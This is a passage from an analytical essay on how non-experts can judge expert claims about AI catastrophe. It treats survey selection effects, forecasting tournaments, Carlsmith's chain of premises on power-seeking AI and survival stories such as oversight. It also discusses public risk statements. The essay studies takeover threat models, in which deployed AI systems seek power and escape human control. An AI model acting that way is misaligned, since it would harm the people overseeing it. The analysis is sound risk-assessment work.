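Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than disagreeing with it. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would also appear if people who were already worried about AI went and read about it. An experiment within the survey could have helped to separate the two explanations. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and then asked about the nine statements again. Opinions moved slightly towards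 concern, but too little to rule out chance. The readings were only a few pages long, so this result doesn't refute Field's suggestion, but there is little support for it beyond the correlations.

### The selection dilemma

People who have never studied a risk mechanism are poor judges of it. They may reject a film's version of it, or accept a claim without noticing a weak step. People who have studied it for years know the arguments much better, but many of them chose to study it because they already believed it. Similarly, theologians usually know the arguments for God's existence better than other people do, but many believed in God before reading any of those arguments.

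Selection in who enters a field can create a strong majority who believe in a risk mechanism, even if no one learns anything new about it. Suppose 1,000 students hear about takeover by misaligned AI, and 100 find it convincing. Thirty of those 100 go on to research it because they think it may be the world's most important problem. Ten of the 900 doubters join them, perhaps because they like the mathematics. The new field has 40 members, and 75% believe in the mechanism, compared with 10% of the original students. If doubters also leave sooner, the majority will grow.

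A survey of the field would show the 75% but not how much of it came from selection. Knowing how people's opinions changed as they learned the details would help more. If eight of the ten doubters became convinced and all thirty believers stayed convinced, that would be evidence for the mechanism. It would be evidence against the mechanism if half of the believers lost confidence, even if most of the field still believed in it.

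None of this shows that the specialists are wrong. They may have become worried about AI because they noticed a good argument early, and epidemiologists worry about pandemics for good reasons. But the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, for instance, reached people who know the arguments unusually well and whose careers probably reflect an early belief in them. Surveying machine learning researchers in general reduces this selection problem, but many of those respondents will have given the mechanism little thought.

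The best judges would be people who learned the arguments thoroughly for some reason other than believing them. A layperson looking for such people would still have to decide who understood the arguments well.

### When only experts can recognize experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen asks when a novice can find an expert. This is easy in some fields. A novice can judge a mechanic by whether the car starts. He can trust the aeronautical engineering profession and its licences without following an engineer's calculations, because planes rarely crash. Nguyen calls such fields obvious, and calls a field subtle if it has no test an outsider could use.

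Outsiders can check a subtle field if a field with obvious results depends on it. Most people cannot assess particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers rely on particle physics. A subtle field without such links is a cognitive island, where only experts can tell who the experts are. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as the most likely examples.

Machine learning is not an island, because anyone can try a chatbot and see that it answers questions. Outsiders can also partly check alignment research, since companies use its methods to make their products follow instructions, and customers can see whether the products do. But this supports trust only in the methods, because no existing product would fail if researchers were wrong about whether far more capable systems would seek power over people. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger,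 Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject in which feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Misaligned takeover is therefore either an island or close to one, which Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp.

Some philosophers have argued that expert advice is useless in fields where only experts can recognize other experts, because novices can't tell whose advice to take and experts don't need it. Nguyen replies that most people are neither complete novices nor complete experts. Someone with partial knowledge may notice that a colleague keeps raising considerations he had missed, and that he accepts them after thinking them through. This gives him a good reason to think that she knows more than he does.

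This method works only if his own judgment is roughly sound. If it is not, he will choose bad advisers, their agreement will make him more confident, and he will choose the next advisers in the same way. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap careful people who are honestly trying to check their beliefs. People on either side of the dispute about AI could fall into one and come to feel that the best-informed people agree with them. An engineer who thinks of AI as a tool may find other engineers the most sensible, while someone who finds the takeover argument compelling may be most impressed by the people who have developed it furthest.

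Nguyen also argues that an island cannot have a public licence, a way of certifying experts that all sides accept. People with different starting beliefs will choose different experts, or rank the same ones differently. This makes it hard to settle the dispute about takeover by asking experts, because the two sides would first have to agree on whom to ask.

### Domain experts and superforecasters

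One response is to ask two groups with different claims to be trusted and have them argue with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. About half were specialists in these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records on short-range questions.

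The participants made their own forecasts and then revised them after working in teams, in a process with four stages. They had to explain their forecasts, and the organizers gave prizes for good explanations. No one can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on long-range questions the organizers rewarded the people who most accurately predicted the other participants' answers. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. In the table below, the medians for AI come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, and the medians for all causes come from the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

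| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The figures for AI come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and the two groups were further apart in percentage points on AI than on any other risk. But both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

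Months of argument changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast was less likely to embarrass them. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

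The main reason to trust the experts is that they had thought about AI for much longer than the superforecasters, but they were also self-selected. Readers of the Institute's announcement quote the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusual even among those who signed up.

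The superforecasters largely avoid the selection dilemma. They qualified by forecasting accurately on other subjects, and the tournament then gave them time and money to study the arguments about AI. But most of their past successes were on political and economic questions about the next year or two. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other people's forecasts, and the participants who were best at this tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. This skill might be a sign of good judgment in general, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which would be easier for members of a small community who often discuss forecasts together.

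The Institute has since checked the short-range forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 in the tournament. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended current trends.

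According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute's summary, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. One of those results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. But the experts expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and were further off than the superforecasters on both. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may have expected faster change in every technology and happened to be right about AI.

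These track records don't settle whom to believe about extinction, although Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can have. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. Questions about benchmarks also cover only the first step of takeover, in which AI systems become highly capable. Nobody has yet scored either group's forecasts of whether such systems would seek power or whether people could stop them.

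Those later steps seem to account for much of the disagreement. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. The question covered extinction from any cause, and only 23 experts answered it. But if the groups had differed mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive, their answers should have come much closer together. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are a reason to trust them more about when such systems will exist, but a much weaker reason to accept their view of what those systems would do. The Institute examined that second question more closely in a later adversarial collaboration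 between people who were worried about AI and people who were not.

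## How far support for a general claim carries over to a specific one

Suppose a layperson believes experts she trusts when they tell her that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe than she had thought. Whether she should also consider a takeover by misaligned AI more likely depends on why the experts are worried, and basic probability theory shows how.

### A mechanism's share of the general claim

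Let G be the general claim that AI causes a catastrophe, and let M be the claim that it does so by one particular mechanism, such as misaligned takeover. M entails G, since a catastrophe by takeover is still a catastrophe. M can therefore never be more probable than G:

P(M) ≤ P(G).

Let E be the experts' testimony. Once the layperson has heard it, her probability for the mechanism should be

P(M | E) = P(M | G, E) × P(G | E).

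The last term is how likely she now thinks a catastrophe is. The term before it is the probability that, if a catastrophe happens, the mechanism causes it. We can call this M's share of G.

Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5 for G and thinks takeover would account for a tenth of the cases where G is true, so P(M) is 0.05. The experts then persuade her with an argument that applies equally to every mechanism, such as that very large changes to society often go badly. Her probability for G rises to 0.9, but takeover's share is still a tenth, so P(M) rises only to 0.09. Philosophers would say that G screens off the testimony from M, meaning that if she already knew G was true, the testimony would not change her probability for M.

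The testimony raises the probability of takeover by a factor of 1.8, the same as for G, but it does this for every other way in which AI could cause a catastrophe. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe that begins on a Tuesday, for example, rises from about 0.07 to 0.13, even though the testimony isn't evidence about the day on which a catastrophe would begin. If the experts were infallible and told her that a catastrophe was certain, P(M) would still only be 0.1. For it to be higher, she would need a reason to think that takeover accounts for more than a tenth of the probability of catastrophe, and testimony of this kind can't provide one.

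### When support for the general claim counts against the mechanism

The share can also fall. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe only by misuse or by misaligned takeover, never both, and the layperson gives each a probability of 0.1. After the experts explain their reasons, she revises her probabilities as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by misuse | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Catastrophe by misaligned takeover | 0.10 | 0.05 |
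| Catastrophe by either route (G) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Takeover's share of G | 50% | 12.5% |

The general claim has become twice as probable and the mechanism half as probable.

This could happen if the experts had found that AI systems give untrained people a lot of help with weapons and reliably do what their users tell them. An obedient system is more useful to a terrorist and less likely to seize power. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that arguments about systems with harmful goals typically assume AI at least as generally capable as humans, whereas misuse may require much less capability. They cite researchers who took a system designed to find medicines and showed that it could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. This is evidence about misuse, but it gives little reason to expect a takeover.

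Now suppose the layperson had heard only that experts think a catastrophe is twice as likely as before, and not their reasons. She would probably have left takeover's share at 50% and concluded that the probability of takeover was now 0.2, which is four times too high.

In general, the change in M is the product of two other changes:

P(M | E) / P(M) = [P(G | E) / P(G)] × [P(M | G, E) / P(M | G)].

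In the example, the probability of G doubles and takeover's share falls to a quarter of what it was, so the probability of M halves. If the share had fallen by less than half, M would have become more probable.

Evidence can also raise the probability of M while lowering that of G. If the experts' reasons had raised the probability of takeover from 0.10 to 0.15 and lowered that of misuse from 0.10 to 0.02, the probability of a catastrophe would have fallen from 0.20 to 0.17. A person could then reasonably become more worried about power-seeking AI but less worried about AI as a whole.

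### Hempel's converse consequence condition

Inferring support for a specific mechanism from support for a general claim applies the converse consequence condition, which the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed in "Studies in the Logic of Confirmation" (1945). Under this condition, evidence that supports a hypothesis also supports every hypothesis that entails it. If the condition were true, any evidence for the general claim would also be evidence for misaligned takeover.

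The condition looks plausible because scientists often seem to reason this way. Newton's theory of gravity approximately entails Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and observations that fit Kepler's laws seem to support Newton's theory too. But Hempel rejected the condition because it has absurd results when combined with another principle he accepted, that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for whatever the hypothesis entails:

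1. The experts' testimony supports the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. "AI will cause a catastrophe and the moon is made of cheese" entails that claim, so by the converse consequence condition the testimony supports it too.
3. This longer claim entails that the moon is made of cheese, so the testimony supports that as well.

If both principles hold, anything that supports one hypothesis supports every hypothesis. Giving up the other principle does not save the converse consequence condition. If support means raising a claim's probability, the other principle is false, because we have just seen evidence that made M more likely and G less likely. But the converse consequence condition is also false, and showing this does not require the moon example. In the misuse example, the experts' reasons make G more likely and M less likely, although M entails G.

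Astronomers had reason to connect Newton's theory in particular with the observations, because it explained Kepler's laws and the fall of objects on Earth with the same force. His case therefore does not need the condition. To infer takeover from expert agreement on the general claim G, we would need a similar reason to connect takeover with whatever made the experts agree.

### Agreement on one premise

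Experts who say that AI will be transformative may not have accepted even G. The gap is easy to see in an argument that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, use to organize the subject:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

They use "extremely powerful" to mean capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, which is more than "transformative" requires. They count humanity as destroyed if AI leads to extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They consider the next few thousand years.

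Cappelen and colleagues then ask how humanity might survive. They describe four survival stories, two in which the first premise is false and two in which the second is:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: AI systems become extremely powerful, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
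- Oversight: some systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. To estimate that probability, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the next fails if the first has, and so on. They give numbers for several imaginary people. Each of the first four rows below gives the chance that a story succeeds if the ones above it have failed.

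| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan nearly agree on the first premise, that extremely powerful AI is coming. Multiplying the chances that each plateau fails gives a probability of 72% for the alignment fan and about 67% for the cultural plateau fan, so both would answer yes to a survey that asked only whether such AI was coming. But if it does come, the alignment fan thinks humanity has a 30% chance of being destroyed, while the cultural plateau fan thinks the chance is 72%. So although the alignment fan is more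 confident that powerful AI is coming, their overall estimate of the risk is less than half the cultural plateau fan's.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that alignment and oversight will save humanity. They expect powerful AI systems to compete with humans for resources, and they think that even a small risk of failed oversight would add up over thousands of years. These are substantial arguments for the second premise, but an expert who has said only that AI will become extremely powerful has not endorsed them.

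Someone can accept both premises without accepting any particular mechanism. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave open whether AI would destroy humanity through military weapons, an engineered virus, gradual economic disempowerment or something else, so their estimates are of G.

### Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith uses the same method on a single mechanism and gives a probability for each of his six premises.

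| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
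| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

No single premise is very improbable, but Carlsmith puts the probability that all of them are true at about 5%. He explains each number. For example, he gives the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the defeat of humanity. But he also thinks a world that had already let AI systems do that much harm would be in a dire position.

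We can use his chain of premises to estimate how much agreement about powerful AI would raise the probability of catastrophe. Suppose experts convinced him that the first two premises were certain, so that highly capable planning systems would exist and companies would want to build them. These are the claims that experts find easiest to accept. If his other numbers stayed the same, the probability of catastrophe would rise from about 5% to about 10%, leaving about a 90% chance of no such catastrophe.

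Carlsmith does not put much weight on the exact result. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022, about a year after he made the work public, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Whether multiplying steps understates the risk

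Some people think this method tends to produce estimates that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president in 2016. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance of passing all six was below 2%. After he passed the first four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the chance implied by prediction markets was 74%.

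Each probability in such a chain has to be conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. Anyone who had seen Trump win four times should have concluded that voters liked him more than expected, and raised his chances at the next stage. In a passage discussed in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver instead judged the later stages by his original view of Trump. The online encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, on Arbital, adds that a low initial estimate may still have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people.

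People can make the same mistake with AI. By the fifth premise of Carlsmith's chain, companies have released dangerous systems and nobody has stopped those systems from causing $1 trillion of damage. Someone who still imagines careful companies and alert governments at that point will estimate too low a chance of a full takeover. Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so may underestimate how closely the premises are related.

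People often argue about this without saying which probabilities they mean. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a book review on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if each stage has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that they all do is only 59% (the result for five stages). A commenter objects that mistakes in the 90% estimates are probably correlated. If each estimate already assumes that the earlier stages went wrong, 59% is correct however strongly the stages are connected. But if each estimate ignores the other stages, the chance that all five go wrong could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, which puts the reviewer's figure near the bottom of the range.

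Splitting an argument into more premises can also lower the final probability for no good reason. Carlsmith notes that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get more than about 26% from six premises or 11% from ten, even if the extra premises are almost certainly true. To check for this, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits the check is weak, because he was used to thinking about the original six. He also points out that using fewer premises can hide how many separate things have to happen.

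Survival stories can also depend on one another. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts with a moderate optimist who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance, which makes the chance of destruction 6.25%. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI systems, but that works only if those systems are aligned. If half the ways oversight could succeed depend on alignment, its chance of success falls to 25% once alignment has failed, and the risk of destruction rises to 9.4%. Grossi gets these numbers by assigning equal probability to options he knows nothing about, a method he admits is controversial. But his point does not depend on the exact figures, because destruction is more likely when the failure of one safeguard disables another than when the safeguards are independent.

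A chain also leaves out catastrophes that happen in some other way. Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound, since someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit his premises, and he leaves out misuse. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) argues more generally, in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, that a chain for one route to destruction gives a minimum for the total risk because it ignores the other routes. He adds that a set of survival stories gives a maximum, because it may leave out some ways of surviving. For instance, many misaligned AI systems might prevent each other from taking over, much as no single human has been able to take over the world.

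Dung recommends using both methods and adding up the probabilities of separate routes to destruction. If the minimum were higher than the maximum, at least one of the estimates would be wrong. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives only a maximum but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be strange if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

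The comparison is generous to them, because people often see others miss parties but have never seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI. But Dung's 5% is a true minimum only if the probabilities of the premises are right. A sceptic who thinks Carlsmith should have given his third premise 4% instead of 40% will not accept it.

### Whether spelling out routes overstates it

Describing the routes to catastrophe in detail can push people's estimates in the other direction. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out the best-known account of this effect in "Support Theory" (1994). They propose that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Someone who compares hypothesis A with its alternative B assigns each an amount of support, *s*, based on the evidence that comes to mind, and her probability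 for A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

When someone splits a general possibility into specific ones, the support they give the specific ones usually adds up to more than the support they gave the general one. In one experiment, people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58% on average. Other people gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. Breaking a category into parts can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make each possibility easier to picture.

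A vivid story can even lead people to judge M more probable than G, which it cannot be. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average, though it was asked about only one way the suspension could happen.

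A reader of a detailed account of AI takeover may react in the same way, because each new detail may make the account more convincing but cannot make it more probable. Listing ten routes to catastrophe may also make the general claim seem more probable. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses this second problem. If ten separate routes each have a true probability of 1%, and a reader gives each one 3% because that seems cautious, she will end up with a total of 30% instead of 10%.

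Support theory gives us a reason not to treat a higher estimate as new evidence if the main thing that changed was the description. It does not show which estimate is more accurate. The people asked simply about natural causes may have forgotten some common diseases, and a reader who thinks vaguely about "AI catastrophe" may likewise have missed a serious danger.

Detailed lists of ways to survive have the same effect in the opposite direction. Grossi considers adding a fifth survival story to the moderate optimist's four, to cover everything that nobody has thought of. If it has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction drops from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If we then split this extra story into four, each with a 50% chance, the probability drops to 0.39%, even though we have learned nothing more about AI. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for putting a number on the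 unknown stories, so any estimate of destruction depends on an assumption about them.

### Low confidence in every mechanism

A person can consistently think that a catastrophe is likely and that every particular mechanism is unlikely. If no two mechanisms can both be the cause of the same catastrophe, then

P(G) = P(M₁) + P(M₂) + … + P(Mₙ) + P(some mechanism nobody has described).

If twelve mutually exclusive mechanisms each have a probability of 5%, the general claim that one of them will occur has a probability of 60%. Someone can therefore consistently think the general claim is likely while doubting each of the twelve mechanisms.

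An expert's probability for the general claim that AI will cause a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of her probabilities for the ways it could happen. If she can think of only three mechanisms and gives each 2%, she can't give the general claim more than 6% unless she also thinks that something nobody has described might cause the catastrophe. To reach 50%, she would have to give that possibility at least 44%, and she would need to justify that figure.

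It is sometimes reasonable to be confident in a general claim without finding any specific version of it likely. An insurer can be almost certain that a 95-year-old customer will die within fifteen years without thinking that heart disease, cancer or any other single cause is likely to be responsible. The insurer has records of how many people of that age die, so it does not have to add up the risk from each cause. Nobody has such records for civilizations that build powerful AI. The nearest substitutes are general arguments, such as the comparison with how humans dominate other animals. These can support the general claim without a mechanism, but they are much weaker evidence than a table of death rates.

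For G to be likely, the mechanisms also can't all depend on the same doubtful assumption. If every mechanism on a person's list requires extremely powerful AI, and she thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone will ever build it, her probability for G can't be above 20%, however many mechanisms she lists. Disagreement about the later steps weakens the case for G less, because if one mechanism fails at one of those steps, the others may still work.

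How much support carries over depends on how closely the mechanisms are connected. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forum post about catastrophes from AI with human-level general abilities, estimates that an existential catastrophe is about equally likely whether people lose control of such AI or keep it. If the two probabilities were exactly equal, proof that humans would always stay in control would not make a catastrophe any less likely. Likewise, proof that a catastrophe was coming would not make loss of control any more likely. On Carlsmith's view, by contrast, loss of control is a large part of the danger, so proof that it would never happen should greatly lower the estimated risk.

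## Agreement on a conclusion for different reasons

A person can think a catastrophe is likely while doubting each mechanism that could cause it. A group can hold that position even if none of its members does, because each member may worry about a different mechanism.

### Three experts who agree on 22%

Suppose three experts consider misaligned takeover, misuse and concentration of power, treating them as mutually exclusive and ignoring any other mechanisms. Each expert gives one mechanism a probability of 20% and the other two 1% each.

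| | Misaligned takeover | Misuse | Concentration of power | Any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 20% | 1% | 1% | 22% |
| Second expert | 1% | 20% | 1% | 22% |
| Third expert | 1% | 1% | 20% | 22% |
| Average | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 22% |

A survey that asked only about the overall risk would show perfect agreement. But for each mechanism, two of the three experts put the chance at 1%, and the average is about 7%. If a journalist reported the 22% and illustrated it with a story about misaligned takeover, two of the three experts would consider the story very unlikely.

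The three experts would have given the same answers to the survey if they had agreed on the mechanisms too, with each giving 20% to takeover and 1% to each of the others. Members of a Delphi panel revise their forecasts over several rounds after seeing each other's answers, but they can also settle on one figure while imagining different causal routes.

Suppose an expert accepts a mechanism if she gives it a probability of at least 10%, and everyone in a group accepts at least one mechanism. If there are only two mechanisms, at least half the group must accept the same one, so a majority can reject each mechanism only if there are three or more. With more mechanisms, each can have fewer supporters. Eight of the ten arguments that AI Impacts lists include a route to catastrophe, so everyone in a group could agree that AI is dangerous even if only one in eight accepted each route.

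### The discursive dilemma

Philosophers call a similar problem the discursive dilemma. The usual example is a court of three judges who must decide whether a man is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if the contract was valid and he did what it forbade. The first judge believes both. The second believes the contract was valid but the man kept to it. The third believes the man did what the contract forbade but it was never valid. A majority accepts each premise, but only one judge thinks the man is liable. He therefore loses if the judges vote on the premises and wins if they vote on the conclusion.

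Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in "Aggregating Sets of Judgments" (2002) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected propositions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, gives every member the same influence and treats every proposition in the same way.

The three AI experts face a version of this if they have to vote yes or no. They reject each mechanism by two votes to one but agree unanimously that AI is a serious danger. Someone who summarized the votes would attribute to the group a view none of them holds, that AI is a serious danger but takeover, misuse and concentration of power are not.

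Unlike a court, the experts don't need to reach a verdict, and a layperson who has the whole table can use it directly. Simple averages also avoid contradiction, since the averages for the three mechanisms add up to 22%. The two premises in the court case settle whether the man is liable, but a real list of mechanisms may be incomplete, so a group could reject every mechanism on it and still consistently expect a catastrophe.

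However, some other ways of combining probabilities bring the problem back. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for three experts is the cube root of the product of their probabilities. Here it gives about 2.7% for each mechanism and 78% for no catastrophe. When we rescale these figures to add up to 100%, the overall risk is about 9.5%, although every expert said 22%. Very low probabilities pull the geometric mean down sharply, so this method treats each expert's 1% as a strong objection to her colleagues' mechanisms, which is reasonable only if she had good grounds for a probability that low.

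### Incompletely theorized agreements

In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that people can often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on a theory that explains why. Two people may both want to protect an endangered species, one because she thinks animals have rights and the other because he thinks humans will benefit. Sunstein thinks judges should often settle for such agreements. They would decide very few cases if they had to agree on a theory first, and leaving deep disagreements alone can show respect.

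Experts on AI risk tend to agree on the general claim and disagree about the particulars. Sunstein calls such agreements incompletely specified. For example, people who all accept freedom of speech may disagree about what it protects. More importantly, the agreements he discusses are mainly about what to do, and a law can protect a species equally well whatever its supporters' reasons. But AI can cause a catastrophe only by some mechanism, so experts who disagree about mechanisms disagree about facts that determine whether the general claim is true.

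Public statements about AI risk combine the two kinds of agreement. People sign them to get something done, and readers then treat the signatures as evidence of what is true.

### A sentence about extinction

The *Statement on AI Risk*, released by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in May 2023, states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when it came out, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its single 22-word sentence implies that there is some risk of extinction but gives no probability, date, cause or remedy.

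The organizers intended this. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or how to prevent them. He also worried that people might object to small details in a longer text, according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). The Center itself recognized eight categories of risk, including AI-designed chemical weapons, complete human dependence on machines and artificial minds that escape control (Los Angeles Times, 2023).

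The signatories had very different views. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. Yudkowsky told Fast Company that the statement sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who think AI will kill everyone by default. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published two days after the statement, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he did not think AI could cause human extinction, the risk that the statement names. He had signed because he thought AI deserved as much effort as pandemics, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

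The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a warning that the risk of extinction from AI was "on scale with nuclear war". This was stronger than the statement itself, in which the signatories said only that the two belong on the same list of priorities. People can have good reasons to prioritize risks of very different sizes.

Critics can also read too much into the sentence. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman traces the warning to the idea that AI systems will design better AI systems until they far surpass humans. In *Will AI kill us all* (2026), he argues that present systems do not come close to improving themselves this way. If he is right, he has answered the signatories who feared this mechanism, but not those who feared that people would use AI to build weapons.

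### Two later statements

In October 2025 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. By a later count, the statement had 71,390 signatures, most of them evidently not from AI experts.

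The statement itself does not describe what superintelligence would do or how likely any harm is. Someone who does not expect a catastrophe could still sign it because she thinks developers should have to demonstrate safety first, or because nobody has asked the public. The institute's introduction lists concerns that range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. It describes the short text as a way to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people know how many others agree, and know that the others know it too. This helps people act together but does not require them to have the same reasons.

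The reasons that Hardin (2026) collected for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* vary. Yoshua Bengio mentions both misalignment and malicious use. The computer scientist Stuart Russell emphasizes extinction, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertisements. The signatories also disagree about what they signed. Russell says it is not a ban in the usual sense, but another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

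The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* comes closer to describing a mechanism. In one version, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed it. They write that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warn that progress may then accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace this work.

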